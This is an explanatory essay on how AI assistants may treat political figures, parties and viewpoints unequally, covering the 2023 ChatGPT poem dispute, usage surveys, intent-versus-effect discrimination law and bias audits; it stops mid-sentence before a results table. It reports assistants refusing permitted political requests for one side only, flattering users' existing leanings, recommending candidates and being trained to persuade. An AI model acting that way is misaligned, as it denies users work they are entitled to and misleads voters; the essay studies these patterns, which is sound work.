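# When AI Models May Treat Political Figures, Parties and Viewpoints Differently

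## What differential treatment by an assistant is

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are products that answer questions and write texts. An assistant consists of a language model (a program that generates text), the company's instructions to that model, and filters that block some requests or answers. Many requests concern politics, and an assistant may handle two similar ones differently. Suppose a user asks for a satirical poem about the leader of the governing party, and the assistant writes it. The user then asks, in the same words, for a poem about the leader of the opposition, and the assistant replies that it prefers not to mock individual politicians.

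The two replies are an example of differential treatment, which means any difference in whether or how an assistant responds that corresponds to the political actor in the request, the viewpoint at issue or the user's politics. A political actor is a politician, party, government or political movement. A viewpoint is a position on a contested political question, whoever holds it. The term "differential treatment" does not imply fault. The opposition leader may have died that morning, which would be a decent reason not to joke, or the refusal may be a chance result that would not recur if the request were repeated.

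### Actors, viewpoints and users

In the example, only the political actor changes. An assistant can also treat viewpoints unequally when a request names nobody. It might write a persuasive essay for higher immigration as asked, but attach a rebuttal to an essay for lower immigration. It can also answer the same request differently depending on who asks. If a user who has mentioned voting for the opposition asks what the new budget does, the assistant might give a gloomier account than it would give a government supporter.

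An assistant can treat party leaders evenly but favor one side on taxation, so even treatment of political figures, parties or viewpoints doesn't guarantee even treatment of the others. These categories also overlap. If the opposition leader is known mainly for her campaign against immigration, a satirical poem about her is partly about immigration. An assistant that avoids jokes on that subject will refuse to write her poem more often than her rival's, even if it has no rule about either leader.

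Treating users differently can look like good service. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a West Virginian, told ChatGPT about his politics and then spent hours going over his ballot with it. He called the chatbot "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that pushes users further in the direction they already lean, leaving them more confident without having learned much.

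### The forms a difference takes

Refusal is the most visible form. The others leave both users with an answer:

- **Refusal:** the assistant writes the satire of one leader and declines the other, or quietly turns in a mild tribute where the user wanted satire.
- **Length and effort:** one leader gets six polished stanzas and the other gets four limp lines.
- **Caveats:** a speech for a wealth tax stands alone, while the speech against it ends with a paragraph of objections.
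- **Tone:** for the same refusal to compromise, one leader is "principled" and the other "stubborn".
- **Choice of facts:** one leader's profile opens with her election victories, the other's with his expenses scandal.
- **Verdicts:** to the question whether a leader has governed well, the assistant answers yes for one and "opinions differ" for the other.

A user who sees only one answer can rarely detect differential treatment. For *The politics of AI* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, researchers asked ChatGPT in separate queries whether Joe Biden and Donald Trump were good presidents. ChatGPT began both answers by saying it was neutral, then listed several "notable accomplishments" for Biden and none for Trump. Either answer would have seemed balanced on its own.

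Tone can be measured across many texts. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, had a range of models write about 290 public figures, including US presidents, senators, governors, judges and journalists, and used another model to score each text as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1) towards its subject. The user-facing models tended to write more positively about figures left of centre than about those right of centre. The models he tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the result describes past models. Comparing the average scores of the two groups also cannot show whether the people in them had comparable records.

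Sometimes an uneven answer has an obvious, innocent explanation. When Johnson asked ChatGPT about immigration in West Virginia's Senate race, it listed several positions for the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito, and hardly any for her Democratic opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. It explained that she had published less on the subject and that it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence, which it would have had to do to make the two accounts equally long.

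### Where a difference can arise

Developers build an assistant in stages, and a political difference can enter at any of them.

Differential treatment may come from the training text. A new model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of documents. According to figures Brookings cites, the training mix for GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was about 60% general web pages, 22% more selective web content, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. If those documents contain more insults about one politician and more tributes to another, the model learns to reproduce both patterns.

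This stage produces a base model, which follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they show it examples of good answers, often written by contractors. Then people, or another AI model, rate its answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Human raters have political views, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that their bias was the one that made him most nervous. A slant can also arise without partisan raters. If raters mark down anything that sounds inflammatory, the model may learn to avoid whichever politician attracts the most inflammatory writing.

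Rozado compared base models with finished ones. On three of his four measures, the base models leaned left only mildly, and less than the finished models. On the fourth, a set of political questionnaires, they scored near the centre. This is consistent with later training adding most of the lean, but the evidence is limited because base models often produce incoherent text, which would shrink any measured lean. Two experimental models in the same comparison, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, provide firmer evidence. Further training on politically skewed text moved them to opposite ends of the spectrum, so later training can override whatever the original documents contribute.

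Written instructions are more direct. A company can start every conversation with a fixed text that tells the model, for example, to offer no opinion on candidates. It can also write guidelines for its raters. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's guidelines in early 2023 had a section on what to do when a user raises a "culture war" topic such as abortion. Filters are separate programs that check requests or draft answers and block some of them. A filter built on a list of candidates' names would treat a politician on the list differently from one the compilers forgot, regardless of what the model itself would have written.

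A user who receives a refusal cannot tell whether it comes from old web pages, a rater's preferences, a sentence in the instructions or a list of names. Batista complained to NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases shape the answers. Asking the assistant for its reasons does not settle the matter, because its explanation is also generated text and may have little to do with the cause.

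Chance also makes differential treatment harder to identify. When the Brookings researchers repeatedly gave the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT the same statement about prosecuting minor offences such as shoplifting, it sometimes answered "Support" and sometimes "Not support". They also found that small changes in wording could alter a response substantially. A screenshot of an assistant writing one poem and refusing another is therefore weak evidence of a pattern. Auditors instead send many paired prompts that differ only in the political actor or viewpoint.

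### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT's poems

The public argument began with screenshots like these. On 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Henry Brechter, managing editor of the media-bias ratings company AllSides, opened an account to repeat a test that was circulating on Twitter. According to AllSides' *Biased AI?*, ChatGPT wrote a poem admiring Biden but declined to write one admiring Trump, explaining that it strove "to remain neutral and impartial". Guynn (2023), in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, quoted a similar refusal, in which ChatGPT ruled out content that was "partisan, biased or political in nature", alongside verses calling Biden "a leader with a heart so true". Both stated reasons would also have applied to the Biden poem.

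Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* reports that a tweet showing the contrast drew 29 million views. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, called the matter "a serious concern". Conservative critics suspected a deliberate rule, and one of them, the commentator Alexander Zubatov, thought some of ChatGPT's disclaimers looked as if engineers had written them by hand. People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never made a rule against discussing Trump or trained ChatGPT to avoid the subject. They said its researchers had already noticed ChatGPT refusing a whole class of requests it should have answered, and could not fully explain why. Semafor suggested the inflammatory-text mechanism as a possible cause: raters had marked down vitriol, the internet contains a lot of vitriol about Trump, and the model had not learned to distinguish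 the subject of Trump from the vitriol about him.

That explanation is plausible, but it comes from insiders and nobody outside could check it. OpenAI did concede in a blog post of 16 February 2023 that its fine-tuning sometimes "falls short of our intent", and Altman promised more neutral default settings. In mid-April the Brookings researchers could still reproduce the refusal. In early May ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem for them, but they could not tell what had caused the change.

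### How many people ask, and what the answers can do

In 2023, this was largely a dispute about a new technology. Assistants have since taken on more political work. Johnson reminded ChatGPT that it had once flatly refused to answer a political question; in September 2026, it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose but declined to tell him how to vote. Other assistants go further. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

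Estimates of how many people use AI chatbots for political information depend heavily on the question pollsters ask. Questions about a particular election produce the lowest figures. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of US adults, or about 20 million people, were doing so, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people in October 2026. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reported that 76% of this group wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) described a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

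Broader survey questions produce much higher numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in March, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, leaving 44% who did. The question asked why people used chatbots this way and offered "never" as one of the answers, which may have led some respondents to name a reason. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, found that 11% got information about the government from a chatbot daily, another 11% at least weekly, 27% less often and 51% never. The daily share was 6% in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information of any kind, and that 13% get news from them.

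Perhaps one American in ten regularly asks an assistant about politics, and up to half have done so at least once. Only 7% of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted chatbots a great deal or quite a bit for information about the government. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* argues that even 15% of voters could decide a close race. Its data weaken that argument somewhat, since only 9% of undecided voters expected to use a chatbot. However, 62% of all respondents planned to use Google Search, which often puts an AI-written summary above its results.

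Experiments have shown that conversations with these systems can change political attitudes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans to talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump model moved about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, voters who opposed the model's candidate shifted by about 10 points. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training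 a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive.

In both cases the researchers told the models to persuade, which ordinary assistants are not supposed to do. A declined poem or an extra caveat surely has a smaller effect on any one reader. But a company's training and instructions affect every user at once, and a slight tilt repeated over millions of conversations is harder to dismiss than a columnist's. Some tilts have a good reason, as ChatGPT's short entry on Fetty Anderson did, and others have none that anyone can name. Which of these differences can be defended, and by what test?

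## Intent and effect in anti-discrimination law

In more than half a century of cases, mostly about jobs, courts have distinguished two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when an employer refuses to hire women. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral rule burdens one group more than another. For example, a rule that employees must be over 1.8 metres tall excludes far more women than men, and may be unlawful if the job doesn't require that height.

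Many anti-discrimination statutes do not list political opinion as a protected characteristic, so much of this law does not directly cover an assistant that refuses to write a poem. The distinction between intent and effect is still useful, because anyone who complains about such a refusal has to decide whether they object to the reason for it or to the pattern across many refusals, and the two complaints need different evidence.

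### Three American cases

Until 1965, the Duke Power Company confined its Black workers at a North Carolina power station to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination, then took effect. On the same day, the company began requiring new recruits to the better departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined without diplomas, before the company imposed these requirements, were doing the work well.

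Lower courts found that the company had not adopted the requirements in order to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The Court held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. This decision created disparate-impact liability.

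Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court declined to apply the same rule to constitutional claims. Applicants to the Washington, D.C., police had to pass a written test of verbal ability, which Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that an unequal effect does not by itself violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that a challenger must show a discriminatory purpose. It did allow judges to infer that purpose from all the circumstances, including the unequal effect.

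In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered what counts as a discriminatory purpose. Helen Feeney did well on Massachusetts civil service examinations but kept ranking below men with lower scores, because state law put every qualified veteran ahead of everyone else. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and the legislators almost certainly knew this. The Court upheld the law, saying that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" it.

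Suppose a company trains its assistant to avoid vitriol, and foresees that the assistant will refuse more requests about one politician because he attracts more vitriol than others. Under *Feeney*, the company acts in spite of that effect. If it adopted the same training to shield the politician from mockery, it would be acting because of the effect, even though the assistant's answers would be identical.

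Disparate-impact liability therefore rests on statutes. After the Supreme Court weakened the doctrine in 1989, Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*). A claim now has three steps. The worker first shows that a particular practice causes an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

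A complainant normally has to identify the "particular practice" behind a statistical gap, not just show that the gap exists. For an AI assistant, that would mean identifying the filter, rater guideline or batch of training data responsible, which outsiders can rarely do. Under the 1991 law, however, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis, and a trained model looks like a good candidate for that exception.

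### Direct and indirect discrimination in Britain

European law uses a similar pair of concepts with different names. Section 13 of the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. Section 19 defines indirect discrimination as applying to everybody a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, when the person applying it cannot justify it.

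British courts can find direct discrimination without a bad motive. In the 1980s, Eastleigh Borough Council, in southern England, offered free swimming to people over the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. When Peter James and his wife, both 61, went to the pool, she swam free and he paid 75 pence. The council only wanted to help people living on pensions and had nothing against men. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided for Mr James by three votes to two. The majority held that he would not have had to pay but for his sex, and that the council's good intentions were no defence.

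The pension age in *James* was itself defined by sex, while veteran status in *Feeney* was only correlated with it (a few veterans were women, and most men were not veterans). This distinguishes the two cases, which look contradictory because both authorities pursued a decent aim and knew whom it would disadvantage. A similar distinction applies to the design of AI assistants. A filter that lists the names of one party's candidates resembles the pension age, while a filter that blocks insulting language, and so catches more requests about one party, resembles the preference for veterans.

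### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American agencies adopted in 1978, gave them a quick way to spot an unequal effect worth investigating. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

Take an invented assistant that fulfils 90 of 100 requests about party A and 70 of 100 about party B. The rates are 0.90 and 0.70, and 0.70 divided by 0.90 is 0.78. That is below 0.8, so the rule flags the assistant. Small changes to the figures show how rough the rule is:

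| Party A fulfilled | Party B fulfilled | Ratio | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 99 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 0.82 | No |
| 87 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.80 | No |

The ratio is the same in both rows, but it ignores sample size, and only the first result needs an explanation. In the first row the assistant refuses 40 requests out of 200. If refusals fell at random, they would split 30 to 10 or more unevenly less than once in a thousand tries. In the second row it refuses four requests out of 20, one about party A and three about party B. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 58% of the time.

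The result also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or refusals. In the third row, the assistant refuses 19 requests about party B for every one about party A and still passes, because the rule is based on successes. That made some sense for hiring, where most applicants fail, but assistants fulfil most requests, so the interesting differences are in the refusals.

The last row is the most awkward because a developer whose assistant produced the results in the first row could satisfy the rule by refusing three more requests about party A, without helping anyone who asked about party B.

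A ratio of 0.78 from 200 requests shows that the assistant fulfilled requests about the two parties at clearly different rates. It does not show that the requests were comparable, that party membership caused the difference, that anyone intended it, or that it was unjustified. The figures would be the same if 25 of the requests about party B had asked for forged election notices and none of those about party A had.

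### What intent could mean for a trained model

Testing for intent rather than effect requires finding someone who had an intention. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists the candidates: the many people whose decisions make up the training data, the developers who choose that data and build and test the system, and the users who apply it in ways nobody foresaw. Banks and colleagues think the intent standard becomes "unworkable, if not incoherent" when applied to AI. That conclusion may be too hasty, because "intent" can mean at least four things here, and some of them are workable.

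Intent can mean the developer's purpose, in the sense that someone at the company wanted one side to fare worse. This reading fits *Feeney* best, and it is what most people mean when they accuse a company of bias. But it covers very few cases. A model could refuse every request about one party for years without anyone intending it, if strangers wrote the lopsided training text, contractors rated answers for politeness and engineers approved the result. Purpose is also difficult to prove from outside the company. In 2022 the US government accused Meta of intentional discrimination in the design and use of algorithms that showed housing advertisements for mostly Black areas disproportionately to Black users. Meta settled and agreed to add a second system that rebalanced who saw the advertisements, so no court ruled on whose intent would have counted.

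Different treatment is much easier to prove when a written rule names a political actor. If an assistant's instructions forbid jokes about the prime minister, anyone who obtains them can see the difference, and under the reasoning in *James* it would not matter that the author only wanted to keep things civil. But whether a rule names someone is a poor guide to its effect. If OpenAI had responded to the complaints of 2023 with an instruction to write about Trump on the same terms as Biden, the instruction would have named two actors in order to end a difference in their treatment. A ban on mocking "any party leader with a criminal conviction" names nobody, but in some countries it would apply to exactly one person.

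Researchers can also look for intent in the model's behaviour. If changing only the name in a request consistently changes the answer over many repetitions, the model has learned to rely on identity. This is the "but for" question from *James*, and it's easier to answer for a model than for a council because an auditor can rerun the same prompt a thousand times with only the name changed.

Swapping names to test for bias works best when the name carries no other relevant information. Researchers who study hiring send employers identical CVs under different names. Replacing one president with another, however, also changes the associated wars, budgets and court cases, any of which might properly alter an answer. A changed answer therefore shows that the name made a difference, but not whether the model responded to allegiance or to facts. The test can also miss unequal treatment. A model may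 treat both leaders' names alike but give worse answers to prompts that use one party's vocabulary, and so serve that party's supporters worse.

Finally, intent can mean knowingly leaving a measured gap in place. Under this reading, a company intends the 90–70 split if its own tests show the split and it ships the assistant anyway. This puts responsibility on people who can act, and no one has to reconstruct how the gap arose. In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court rejected this reading as a matter of constitutional law, because awareness of a consequence is not a purpose. The practical objection seems weightier to a company deciding whether to audit its assistant at all, because if knowledge creates liability, the safest course is not to measure. A fair version of this reading would have to treat a company that avoided an obvious test as if it had run one.

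The readings give different results for ChatGPT's refusal to praise Trump in 2023. OpenAI says there was no purpose or written rule behind it, but changing the name clearly changed the answer. OpenAI also knew about the problem before the refusal stopped, but if it was trying and failing to fix the problem, it hardly chose to keep it.

The name swap is the most useful of the four for someone outside the company because it requires no access to documents or motives. It establishes a cause but provides little evidence of blame, which depends more on what the company knew and how long it then waited to act.

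### The argument over liability for effects

Intent is hard to establish in a model, which makes it appealing to judge the model by its effects. Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model never sees an applicant's race but learns that customers of certain shops and banks, or residents of certain districts, default more often. Because race is correlated with where Americans live and what their parents owned, the model reproduces racial disparities that nobody asked for. They argue that disparate impact is the main legal framework that covers such a case. Legislators also seem to favor focusing on effects. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveyed 75 state and federal bills on discrimination by AI and found that over 80% of them regulated what systems produce.

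Opposition to disparate-impact liability has become official policy in Washington. Its fullest statement is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law. The opinion argues that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, and that an employer who fears a lawsuit over these disparities will make decisions by race to reduce them.

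Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than others, and said it feared a disparate-impact claim. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court found that the city had discriminated against them. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that courts should use unequal effects only to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination, and should uphold a requirement that has any rational business purpose.

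Defenders reply that the doctrine never condemned a disparity as such. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) explains that even when an employer has justified a practice, a worker can still win by showing that a different one would meet the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm. This answers the objection well for *Griggs*, where the tests had little to do with the work and the company could drop them without losing anything it needed. The answer is less complete for AI, because Banks and colleagues concede that a more accurate model may produce larger disparities by picking up real inequalities that help to predict the outcome. They add that a model that satisfies one reasonable measure of fairness between groups typically cannot satisfy another.

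Only part of this dispute applies to political assistants. The constitutional objection concerns decisions based on race, and a private company makes no such decisions when it compares its assistant's answers about two parties. The worry about adjusting the numbers still applies, because a developer under pressure to equalise results could have its assistant pad a thin record with praise or, as in the last row of the table, refuse a few more requests about the favoured party. Competing measures are also a problem here. An assistant that refuses equally often for both parties may still attach more caveats to one party's speeches, and closing one gap can widen another.

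Effects therefore seem more useful for deciding what to investigate than for assigning fault. A large, repeatable gap justifies asking the developer for an explanation. Treating the gap itself as the offence would encourage developers to choose whichever fix narrowed the gap with the least effort.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The federal government began to retreat from disparate-impact liability in April 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, telling agencies to stop relying on it wherever they could. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on employment on 9 June 2026. Three days later it issued another, concluding that the main federal law on fair lending does not create disparate-impact liability.

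Other agencies followed over the summer. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the department would treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional, whatever their effects. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate impact cases in August, according to Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

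The four-fifths rule may soon be removed from federal guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December. Auditors can keep using the ratio either way, since calculating it does not depend on the guidelines.

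Title VII still contains the three-step test, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it, as the National Law Review stresses. Although the Office of Legal Counsel cannot bind the courts or overrule *Griggs*, the Supreme Court could overrule it. Banks and colleagues see a warning in *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 decision that moved a voting-rights test based on effects much closer to one based on intent. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the June opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep checking their hiring tools for unequal effects.

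Texas has written the narrower view into a law on AI. Chapter 552 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class, and says that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. The words "by itself" allow statistics as supporting evidence, much as *Davis* did. The law also gives companies a reason to test their systems, because a developer who discovers a violation through its own testing has a defence.

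Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the statute, and a company first has 60 days to cure the violation. The statute defines a protected class by reference to existing civil rights laws and lists race, colour, national origin, sex, age, religion and disability, but not party or political opinion. An assistant that refused to write about one Texas party would therefore probably fall outside this provision, even if its developer intended the refusal.

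Texas's employment statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases*, still lets workers challenge a practice for its disparate impact. A Texas employer whose hiring software rejects far more women than men could therefore lose under that statute, while the software's developer, who had no intent to discriminate, complied with the AI law. In Britain, the employer would also face a claim of indirect discrimination under section 19, and the applicant would not have to prove intent.

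## Which political actors and requests are comparable

A worker who complains of worse treatment must identify a comparator, someone who was treated better and whose case is alike in all relevant respects apart from the protected characteristic. If a haulage firm dismisses a Black driver for drinking at work, a white driver who did the same and kept his job is a better comparator than a white accountant who kept arriving late.

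In discrimination cases, American courts ask whether the two people being compared were "similarly situated", but they disagree about how similar the two must be. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail* (1976), a transport company accused three employees of stealing antifreeze, dismissed the two white men and kept the Black man. The Supreme Court let the white men sue and said that the comparison did not require precisely equal guilt. Some lower courts still demanded "nearly identical" circumstances. The federal appeals court in Atlanta dropped that phrase in *Lewis v. Union City* (2019), but its replacement, "similarly situated in all material respects", is also strict. Jacqueline Lewis, a Black detective, lost her job after her doctor advised against the Taser and pepper-spray exposure that her training required. The city gave two white officers who failed fitness tests 90 days to fix the problem.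 The court rejected them as comparators because the city had acted years apart, under different policies and over different conditions.

The appeals court in Chicago is less strict about which cases are comparable. *Coleman v. Donahoe* (2012) concerned Denise Coleman, a Black clerk whom the Postal Service dismissed after she told her psychiatrist that she had thoughts of killing her supervisor. Two white men who had threatened a colleague with a knife got short suspensions. The court accepted the men as comparators because their cases had enough in common with hers for a meaningful comparison.

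Under Britain's Equality Act, there must be "no material difference" between the circumstances of a person claiming discrimination and those of the person they are compared with. The second person can be hypothetical, so a claimant can argue about how the employer would have treated an imaginary colleague. In *Shamoon* (2003), Lord Nicholls suggested that tribunals could sometimes avoid "arid and confusing disputes" over the choice of comparison by first asking why the claimant was treated as she was.

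Accusations of political bias need a comparator too, though people rarely name it. In 2023, ChatGPT refused to write a poem admiring Trump but wrote one admiring Biden. The refusal alone didn't show bias, and the contrast mattered only if the two poems were the same kind of request. Even a reader who calls a single answer slanted is comparing it with an imagined balanced answer, much like the imaginary colleague used as a comparator in British discrimination law.

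An assistant's answers to the same request also vary by chance, so auditors need to know how much. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) used this variation as the baseline when testing whether ChatGPT's memory of users slanted its answers.

### Changing only the name

The most closely matched pair of requests uses the same sentence and changes only the name. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted each of 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from European news reports and asked language models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person named. They collected nearly 25 million answers across seven models and six languages.

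A sentence crediting X with helping to end a conflict is equally favourable whoever X is, so the label should not change with the name. To measure how much it did change, they calculated the entropy of the labels for each sentence and averaged it over all 450:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of names that received a given label. If all 1,319 names get "positive", the entropy is 0. If 90% get "positive" and 10% get "neutral", it is about 0.47 bits. An even split among the three labels gives the maximum, about 1.58 bits.

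All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. Entropy does not show which politicians the labels favour, so Elbouanani and colleagues also averaged the labels by political alignment. The models labelled the same sentences as more positive towards left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians, and more negative towards right-wing and far-right ones. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in larger models than in smaller ones.

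In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the politicians' real names with invented ones matched for gender, birth year and country. Most of the political pattern disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. Associations with the real politicians had apparently made the models less accurate, which counts against the argument that a politician's reputation is evidence of what a journalist meant. Small differences remained, with women's names scoring a little higher than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names scoring lower.

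The models were mostly small and are all now old, but the comparison is about as good as any in this field. It is also narrow, because the researchers discarded any sentence that a new name would make misleading, such as one that begins "US President Donald Trump". They had to do this, but it removed the cases in which the politicians' offices and records matter, which are the cases most users ask about.

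### Matching opposing positions

Where a new name would also change the facts, auditors usually match actors or positions that play similar roles on opposite sides.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents a test of this type, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence, and each pair requests the same kind of work once from each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as grader, then judges whether the first answer is better, the second is better or they are similarly helpful. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs for which the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half.

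The meaning of "helpful" depends on the task. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader should reward arguments for their evidence and persuasiveness, stories for originality and craft, and analysis for thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on the test, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Two equally curt refusals could pass as "similarly helpful", so Anthropic reported refusals separately. Refusal rates ranged from near zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

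The models themselves were not fully comparable, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores.

Anthropic was also grading its own products with its own model, so it had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, but most pairs pass, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.55 with 92% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 82% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

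Claude and GPT-5 differed most in their grading of Llama 4. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains in an appendix that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one only said that the issue was complex, or when one side got a noticeably better argument. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on a judgement about what makes two answers equal.

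Newer Claude models score close to the maximum on this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to convince the user of a position.

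### Two measures of consistency

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports much less favorable results. Phan, Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, matched 50 subjects associated with the American left to 50 associated with the right. The pairs included socialism and capitalism, Planned Parenthood and the National Rifle Association, and *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The researchers then asked models to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each subject was. They used five wordings of each request, from "Argue that" to "Don't hold back!", for a total of 1,000 pairs.

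For the first measure, Sentiment Consistency, a judge model reads both answers together and looks for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques. These include hedging awkward facts while stating convenient ones flatly, and burying an unwelcome point in the middle of a paragraph. The judge then marks the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For the second measure, Helpfulness Consistency, the judge reads each answer alone and marks it as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful.

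A model can easily raise either score at the expense of the other. One that fills every answer with caveats treats both sides alike but helps neither. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, came close to this, scoring 48.6% for sentiment and 24.4% for helpfulness. A model that argues hard for whatever the user wants will score well on helpfulness but badly on sentiment, even if it argues equally hard for both sides, because Phan and colleagues regard each such answer as manipulative in its own right. Their sentiment score thus reflects a view about how an assistant should argue, as well as measuring symmetry.

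The name Helpfulness Consistency is also slightly misleading, because the score is an average. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, and so does a model that half helps both. Only the sentiment judge, which is given the answers side by side, can distinguish the two models.

With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the results were:

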